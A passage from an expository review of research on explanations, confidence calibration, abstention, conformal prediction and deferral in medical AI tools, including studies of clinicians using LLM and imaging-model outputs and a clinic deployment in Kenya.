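Rudin's case for readable models is weaker for images and free text. A single pixel means nothing, so a score that assigned points to each pixel would be unreadable. She suggests networks that compare an image with earlier cases, but a radiologist may not know which similarities the network used to match two images. Free text is no easier, since even INTERNIST-1, which was readable, needed years of work and a fixed vocabulary. Rudin proposes a rule that would forbid an unreadable model only where a readable one performs equally well. It could affect many risk scores but probably not today's diagnostic LLMs.

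Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations added to complex models but draw a different conclusion. They argue that current methods are unlikely to give clinicians good reason to trust a decision about an individual patient. They would rather test models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and warn against requiring explanations before a model can be used. Supporters of this view often compare AI with drugs that doctors prescribe because trials have shown they work, even though nobody knows exactly how.

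Cinà and colleagues call this a false choice, because a hospital can demand both thorough testing and an explanation. They also question the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how the machine can fail, and AI may be more like the machine than the drug. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may differ from a hospital's own patients. An explanation could reveal that a model relies on something absurd before anyone spends money on a trial. (Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.)

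They concede that explanations of images are hard to use, since a highlighted kidney doesn't show that the network recognized a kidney. But they argue that patient records are different, because if an explanation names a patient's glucose level, a clinician can judge whether that makes sense. This is a fair point about readability, but the explanation may still not be faithful, since a sensible-looking contribution from glucose can be a poor approximation of what the model did.

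The network that used the word "portable" shows why both sides are partly right. A test on new patients from the same hospital might not reveal the problem, because the word would be just as informative there. A test at another hospital could show that accuracy falls, but not why. A faithful heat map could point to the cause, but could not show how many patients the network would misdiagnose.

In the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*, Ghassemi recommends explanations for auditing a model and finding its biases, but fears that they make physicians too trusting at the bedside. An auditor can compare hundreds of explanations and repeat the tests with changed inputs, while a physician has only one explanation for one patient. Experiments with clinicians are needed to find out whether that explanation helps the physician catch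 a wrong answer.

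## Whether explanations help clinicians find errors

An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to expose a wrong answer. If an LLM diagnoses a heart attack in the man with the torn aorta and cites an abnormal ECG, the physician can look at the normal ECG and see that something is wrong, whatever actually produced the answer. But an explanation prevents a mistake only if all of the following are true:

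1. The explanation contains a sign that the answer is wrong.
2. The clinician reads the explanation and, where necessary, checks it against the patient.
3. The clinician recognizes the sign as a flaw.
4. The clinician changes the decision, and changes it for the better.

If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the clinician corrects only 41% of the AI's errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Explanations can also make other wrong answers more convincing. Most experiments measure only the net effect on accuracy, but some give an idea of which step fails.

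### Whether people check

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people check AI answers outside medicine. They asked 208 people recruited online whether they would use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research first. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict with one click. They used these documents less often when the AI also gave a written explanation, but they did consult them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

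This is a reasonable way to save time, but it fails when a wrong answer comes with an explanation that looks good. Participants still rated the documents as the most useful information they had, and clinicians may check more carefully than people who have nothing at stake. But Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that even an explanation with random content can increase trust in an AI.

### Heat maps that show an obvious flaw

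In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of whether clinicians recognize a flaw that an explanation reveals. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were in patients who had trouble breathing. Each clinician saw two vignettes without AI and six with an AI's predictions, and half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

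The researchers had trained some of the models to be biased. One gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows the clinicians' accuracy from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

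| AI's predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73% | – |
| From a standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| From a biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points compared with working without AI, so the drop can't just reflect the loss of good advice. Most of it came from lower specificity. Showing heat maps reduced the drop by only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

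Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered the flaw in the heat maps obvious and had expected participants to notice it. The accuracy figures can't show whether the clinicians who went wrong ignored the maps, misunderstood them, or noticed the flaw and followed the AI anyway. A lack of background knowledge probably contributed, since 66.7% of participants didn't know that an AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A clinician unaware of this problem may not see why a highlighted collarbone matters. Training might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

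Heat maps also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map to the prediction raised this to 88.5%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

### Written reasons that contain errors

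Readers may not notice the errors in a written explanation, even though it is easier to understand than a heat map. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave three experienced doctors 500 sets of patient complaints, each with the diagnosis from the patient's record and an explanation written by GPT-3.5. The prompt named the diagnosis and asked GPT-3.5 to explain why the complaints fit it, rather than to assess whether they did.

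The doctors decided whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, first with the explanation and later without it. They didn't know where the explanations came from.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 40 | 9 | 28 |
| Accepted the diagnosis only with the explanation | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Accepted it only without the explanation | 11 | 17 | 7 |

All three accepted more diagnoses when they had an explanation. Much of the extra agreement may have been correct rather than overreliance, because the diagnoses came from physicians who had seen the patients.

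It is more worrying that the doctors often missed errors in the explanations themselves. All three doctors accepted the diagnosis in 388 cases. At least one doctor reported an error in the explanation in 115 of these cases (30%), but two or more did so in only 20 (5%). Umerenkov and colleagues say that many of the errors reported by only one doctor were real, which means the other two had missed them.

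One of the researchers, who had medical training, then reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had rejected. The doctors' comments mentioned invented symptoms in 12 of them, while the researcher found such symptoms in 24. These should be among the easiest errors to catch, because the patient's actual complaints were next to the explanation. Newer LLMs probably invent fewer symptoms than GPT-3.5 did, but that doesn't make readers better at noticing the ones that remain.

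### Step-by-step reasoning or a ranked list

The strongest evidence in favor of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In late 2025, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from a 2024 version of GPT-4:

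- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- one diagnosis with the reasoning that led to it, step by step.

The table compares the other radiologists with the control group of 24, who had no AI. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when that diagnosis was wrong. For the list, GPT-4's diagnosis is the one in first place. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and the second is for cases where it wasn't.

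| GPT-4's output | Radiologists | Gain in accuracy over no AI (plausible range) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% in first place, 80% in the top five | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30.4% |

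Only step-by-step reasoning produced a clear gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, and so follow good advice and override bad advice. This conclusion fits the comparison with the ranked list but not the one with the single diagnosis. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those given a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation.

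Radiologists were no less likely to follow a correct diagnosis from GPT-4 when its reasoning was flawed. They followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. They may have recognized the right diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the reasoning.

GPT-4 gave better answers when it reasoned first, which explains part of the gain. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with reasoning, 15 with a single diagnosis and 13 with the list, counting only the diagnosis ranked first. One more right answer in 20 raises GPT-4's accuracy by five percentage points, and could raise radiologists' accuracy by nearly as much if they adopt that answer. The reasoning group beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points, so GPT-4's better answers could account for much of the difference.

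To check this, the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists were right in 77.6% of these cases without AI, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning. Reasoning no longer had an advantage over the other formats.

This doesn't prove that reasoning is useless, because the percentages and group sizes suggest that only eight of the 20 cases were left, and radiologists did well on those even without AI, so there was little room for one format to do better. In another analysis, the researchers used all 20 cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. Reasoning still did better than both other formats. But with so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a format from the difficulty of the cases GPT-4 got wrong in that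 format. The experiment is good evidence for having this model reason before it answers, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helps radiologists catch errors.

The ranked list had the opposite of its intended effect. Listing alternatives is supposed to keep physicians from settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which makes readers less likely to think of a disease that isn't on it. This can't fully explain the result, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list.

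The seven cases may also have been ones that radiologists tend to get wrong in the same way as GPT-4, much as physicians in the Spanish consultations made the same mistakes as an AI they couldn't see.

### Lay people, primary care physicians and specialists

The same explanation can affect a beginner and an expert differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs of skin conditions. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 images, with and without AI. The AI was wrong about two of the images.

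Everyone saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by an LLM. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the AI's help.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

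The LLM's explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Compared with no explanation, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects held for other AIs, written explanations would improve lay people's average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). The improvement would come from people trusting the AI more, not from finding its errors.

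GPT-4V explained the answers of a separate image network. It rarely invented signs of disease, and more often applied real criteria to ambiguous features. In one case, the network had mistaken an unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma but can also occur in harmless moles. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

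In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest without any explanation (25.8 points) and smallest with the LLM's reasons (17.7 points), though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong AI answers barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them.

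Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. But when a group is right only 11.5% of the time, bad advice can't lower its score much. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also leave the score unchanged. Even with AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only about a third of the time, although the AI was right in roughly 79% of cases. They may have been reluctant to follow the AI in general rather than good at spotting its mistakes.

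A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives some support to the idea that expertise protects. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was. This measure has a similar weakness, because it also counts people who ignored the AI but didn't know the answers to the questions it got wrong. The share of deferential physicians was up to 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer and the LLM's reasons before giving their own answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is more cautious about the protection than the researchers are, saying that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

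Explanations that use specialists' own terms may help them a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's answer alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation of the kind a dermatologist might give. With the explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study of this approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and increased their trust in the AI, which is useful only to the extent that the AI is reliable.

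Reviews of the wider literature don't show a consistent benefit from explanations. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reports that the correctness of the AI's advice and clinicians' prior attitudes toward AI had more consistent effects than explanations did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but it also links overreliance to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring.

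These results suggest that explanations are most likely to help readers find errors when they know enough to judge the explanations. A dermatologist can decide whether a border is irregular, while a lay person mostly has to trust the AI. For a primary care physician with an unfamiliar rash to diagnose, a plain answer from an accurate AI may be more useful than an explanation. But in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay people who had misread a radiology report sometimes switched to the right answer after seeing an AI's explanation for a wrong answer.

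### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Most of the explanations in these experiments defend the AI's answer. A clinician who suspects that the answer is wrong has to find the evidence against it alone. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend" and contrasts it with evaluative AI, which sets out evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the clinician. For the man with the torn aorta, such a tool might show:

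| Possible diagnosis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Sudden chest pain, high blood pressure | Normal ECG, pain that moved to the back, unequal pressures in the arms |
| Aortic dissection | Sudden pain that moved to the back, unequal pressures, high blood pressure | Nothing marked on the chest X-ray (weak, because the X-ray can look normal) |
| Clot in the lungs | Sudden chest pain | Unequal pressures remain unexplained |

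The main advantage of evaluative AI is that physicians can see signs of an error even if the AI would have favored the wrong disease. A physician who suspects a heart attack would see the unequal pressures listed as evidence against that diagnosis. The ranked list in the radiology experiment also offered alternatives, but it justified each diagnosis rather than systematically presenting the evidence against it. Its poor results show that adding alternatives isn't enough, but they don't settle whether evaluative AI works.

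The AI still selects which evidence to show and how to describe it, so it can favor one diagnosis without recommending it. Leaving out the recommendation also withholds useful help when the AI is much more accurate than the clinician. The primary care physicians in the skin experiment would probably have improved much less if they had received only arguments about each rash.

A tool can also make a recommendation and keep the objections visible. *CHORAL* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents interpret data that patients collect about themselves, and clinicians can see where the agents disagreed before the final assessment. One clinician said that with a single-agent version, they had to work out for themselves which part of the reasoning they disagreed with. Clinicians' ratings of how far they could rely on the system as a reference rose from 4.34 to 4.68, which could be due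 to chance. These opinions about the design don't show that clinicians caught more errors with it.

Xu and colleagues suggest a compromise that takes less reading. The tool would give a brief reason in routine cases and show conflicting features or similar images only when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Clinicians would then do the extra reading only when at least one of the two diagnoses must be wrong. But if the physician and the AI both diagnose a heart attack, the tool would not show the evidence for a torn aorta.

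## Confidence and when the system should decline to answer

A tool can also attach a number to its answer, such as "heart attack, 80% likely". If such numbers were reliable, physicians would know which answers to check, and the tool could withhold the doubtful ones. A number is quicker to read than an explanation, but a clinician can't compare it with the patient.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

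Suppose a program estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 60 of them have it. The program is poorly calibrated, because its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated program makes that estimate for 100 patients, about 80 of them have the disease.

An accurate AI can still be poorly calibrated. For example, if it is right in 90% of cases but its confidence score is always 99%, it is overconfident.

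Ranking patients correctly doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are sick, and a program gives those 10 a risk of 40% and everyone else a risk of 30%. Every sick patient ranks above every healthy one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But the program's risks add up to 31 expected cases instead of 10. A program that gave all 100 patients a risk of 10% would predict the correct total but couldn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

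Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British scores that predict cardiovascular disease within ten years. In a test on two million patients, the scores ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the traditional treatment threshold of 20% it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

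A score can overestimate risk if it was developed where the disease was more common. Overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns from too little data, tends to make high risk estimates too high and low ones too low. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, notes that statisticians can often correct the probabilities without rebuilding the model, but improving how it ranks patients by risk usually requires better data or a new model.

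### The probability at which treatment is worthwhile

Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* the harm of treating one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment brings an average benefit of *pB* and an average harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. The benefit is larger when

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

If *B* is nine times *H*, the threshold is 10%. Now suppose a program reports 5% for 100 patients whose true risk is 15%. A physician who follows the rule treats none of them, including the 15 who are sick. Treating all 100 would have brought a benefit of 15 × 9*H* = 135*H* and a harm of 85*H*, so the patients lose a net benefit of 50*H* because of the program's error. A report of 40% would have been further from the truth but would have led to the right decision, so calibration matters most near the threshold.

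Physicians rarely write down *B* and *H*, but every threshold implies a ratio between them. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, treating at 5% means regarding an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Patients may weigh these harms differently, and a tool can't determine their preferences from a scan. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds those preferences to the formula.

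Physicians can also order a test before they decide. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for this choice. The physician should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test first if it is between the two, and treat without further testing if it is above the upper one. The lower threshold for aortic dissection is low, so a probability of 8% may justify a scan.

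### Getting a confidence figure from an LLM

An LLM's confidence in its answer is different from the patient's risk. If an LLM explains a surgical risk score of 12% and adds that it is 95% confident, its confidence is not evidence that the score is correct. Barone and colleagues point out that only a comparison with what happened to similar patients can provide that evidence.

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 specialties and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They then grouped the answers by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

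| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |

Gemini was the second most accurate model but fifth in calibration. The average error varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin questions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, although each specialty had only 100 questions.

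A confidence figure can have a small calibration error and still not help clinicians find mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time would have no calibration error if it gave every answer a confidence of 90%, but a clinician couldn't use that figure to tell which answers were wrong.

Token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, can be a better guide to whether an answer is right than the model's stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures in nine LLMs on 2,522 US medical licensing exam questions. All nine usually gave confidence levels above 80%, whether their answers were right or wrong. For GPT-4o, the probability of the chosen answer letter separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of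 0.87, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence.

A diagnosis can have several names, unlike an exam answer that is a single letter. If a model divides its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", the probability of each name understates the model's confidence in the diagnosis. Some companies don't give users these token probabilities, and they weren't available for Claude or Gemini when Bentegeac and colleagues ran their study. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on human feedback makes its token probabilities less reliable.

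Anyone can ask a model the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* describes a way to do this for questions about medical images. The model answers each question 15 times at a high temperature, and the software groups answers that mean the same thing. If the answers fall into many groups, the software treats the model as uncertain.

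Agreement between repeated runs of a model is weak evidence that its answer is correct when the same mistake affects every run. A false entry in the patient record can cause this, and so can missing medical reasoning. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to measure the confidence of several LLMs, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on problems they often got wrong, and found that the models were overconfident.

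Asking other models may reveal an error that one model makes repeatedly. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, the combined answers of five LLMs were generally at least as accurate as those of the best single model. But models can share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. For this reason, *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, which put 31 statements about obesity drugs to 11 LLMs, does not count the replies as 11 independent opinions. Shared mistakes also limit warnings such as the traffic light built from three models' ratings.

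No method of estimating a model's confidence works best everywhere. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 methods on three datasets. On cases adapted from licensing exams, asking the model how confident it was did markedly worse than using token probabilities or agreement, which is consistent with the results of Bentegeac and colleagues. But on two sets of doctor–patient conversations, some ways of asking did better. The advantage of token probabilities may therefore come partly from testing on exam questions.

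Ren and colleagues argue that confidence should also reflect how much information is missing. Their method, MedConf, looks up the typical symptoms of the model's preliminary diagnosis, then checks which of them the patient has, which findings conflict with the diagnosis, and which symptoms nobody has asked about. It beat the existing methods in their tests. But because it starts from one diagnosis, such as a heart attack, it might not detect that a test for a different diagnosis is missing.

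### Declining to answer

A tool can use any of these figures to decline to answer when its confidence is too low. Coverage is the share of cases it then answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends reporting both, because a tool can look very accurate by answering only easy questions.

GPT-4o's exam results show the trade. The table applies the rates that Bentegeac and colleagues reported to 1,000 questions.

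| GPT-4o answers | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 890 | 110 | 0 | 100% | 11% |
| Only if stated confidence is high | 587 | 29 | 303 | 62% | 5% |
| Only if token probability is high | 703 | 14 | 187 | 72% | 2% |

Token probabilities are better on both counts here, but a rule based on them still withholds about 13 right answers for every wrong answer it shows. The researchers also chose the cutoffs using the same questions they used to test the rules, which probably makes both rules look slightly better than they are. For token probability, the best cutoff was so high that it rounds to 100%.

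Developers can offer the model "I don't know" as an answer option instead of setting a cutoff. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-14B, chose this option for 22% of questions. That fell to 1.3% when the prompt also included example questions, although the model answered only 62% of the questions correctly. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites two studies that found models rarely decline where it matters clinically. It also warns that relying on a model to decline can harm patients with uncommon conditions if the model is well calibrated on average but overconfident about those conditions. The model then answers cases that it should hand over.

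Declining is more useful if the tool also identifies what is missing. For the man with the torn aorta, "measure the blood pressure in the other arm" is better advice than "ask a specialist". Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let three LLMs choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more piece of information and handing the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic patients and showed the models each one with 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the available information. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations.

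When given all the available information, Gemini made a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen requested more information in half of the cases. Qwen had not been told that there was nothing more to request, so these requests were more reasonable than they may seem. It made a diagnosis more often after receiving a fact it had requested than after receiving a random one (68% versus 57%), but this difference could be due to chance, and its diagnoses were not reliably more accurate. Compared with a version that could only answer or decline, adding the option to request information prevented some wrong diagnoses but also lost some correct ones.

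### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* sets out the usual method. A hospital wanting sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time could proceed as follows:

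1. Run the model on 99 patients whose diagnoses are known and who were not in its training data.
2. For each patient, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.85, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of 15% or more.

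If the model gives the man with chest pain a 60% probability of a heart attack, 25% of dissection and 10% of a clot in the lungs, the set contains heart attack and dissection. A tool could answer when the set contains one diagnosis and hand the case to the clinician when it contains several.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but the new patients must come from the same kind of population as the 99. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so it doesn't mean that this man has a 90% chance of having one of the two listed diseases. If 20 of 1,000 patients had an aortic dissection, the sets could leave it out for all 20 and still reach 90%, as long as they included the correct diagnosis for 900 of the other 980.

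Sets can also miss the right answer more often than intended when patients or equipment differ, just as other tools can do worse in new hospitals. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested a pancreatic cancer model on a different group of patients. The sets were meant to include the right answer 95% of the time, but none of four conformal methods got much above 85%. A set that contains the right answer may still be a poor guide. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with several experts' labels for the same images. The sets reliably included the correct class but often added unlikely ones.

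### Learning when to hand over a case

An uncertain AI should hand over a case only if the clinician is likely to do better. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the clinician 40%, handing over the case makes an error more likely.

CoDoC, a research system that Google presented in 2023, learns from past cases when to rely on an existing image-reading AI and when to defer to a clinician. For each case, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, but not the image. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) explains how it estimates, for every possible score, whether the AI or the clinician is more often right. Because past data contain few cancers, it smooths these estimates so that a handful of cases can't determine which one it relies on. It typically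 accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and sends cases in between to a clinician.

Before CoDoC, *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) described a network trained to hand over uncertain cases. But CoDoC works with an AI that a hospital has bought and can't modify. Google tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a further opinion can settle disagreements.

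| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Radiologists | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Sensitivity is low throughout because the researchers counted cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram. With the first setting, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity and raised about a fifth fewer false alarms, going by the table's rounded figures. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) gives the reduction as 25%. Radiologists would also have had about two-thirds less reading to do.

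A rule of this kind can help only if clinicians outperform the AI at some scores and not at others. Google also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. CoDoC improved specificity for three of them, but for the other two, no rule based on their scores could have made a significant difference.

The score alone may also be a poor measure of the AI's certainty. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which the AI produced a separate estimate of its uncertainty. Researchers set the cutoffs on half of 41,469 past mammograms and tested them on the other half. The AI's readings counted as certain for 38% of that second half, and it would have read those without a radiologist, with almost no change in cancers detected (6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7) or women recalled (23.6 instead of 23.9). Its readings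 were more often uncertain for younger women with dense breasts, so radiologists would still have read most of those mammograms.

One early cancer that radiologists had caught, in a 52-year-old woman, would have gone undetected because the AI was wrongly certain. The first radiologist had missed it too.

Both studies used existing readings, so neither changed how the radiologists worked. In a live service, radiologists would see mainly the cases the AI found difficult, and would probably know it. They might read more carefully, recall more women or tire sooner, but past readings can't show which.

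## What happens to care and patients in working clinics

In a working clinic, a decision-support tool may improve clinicians' notes and plans, reduce their errors, or make patients healthier. These outcomes are easy to confuse. If the software prompts a clinician to record a child's temperature, she writes a better note. But she avoids an error only if the temperature should change the treatment, and the child benefits only if he would not have recovered anyway.

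Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether feedback from an LLM improved health workers' decisions as well as their written plans. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after the feedback. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read some of the notes, without knowing which plans had AI help, preferred the assisted ones. But physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. With the LLM's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more anemia and urinary infection tests that did, and they did not find significantly more disease.

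Most studies of these tools rely on reviewers who see only the patient's notes. These reviewers can judge whether a plan is consistent with the notes, but they cannot check whether the notes describe the patient accurately.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a one-year internship and works without a physician in the room. Penda's AI Consult tool checks the officers' work.

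In the first version, from February 2024, the officer had to click a button and choose what to get feedback on. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) that officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Poor advice was probably not the main reason, since Penda's own quality team audited 100 visits and rated the AI's output as good or outstanding in 85 and harmful in none.

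The second version, from January 2025, automatically sends the record so far to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medication. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

- Green means no concerns, and a check mark appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
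- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow alert for a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

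Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

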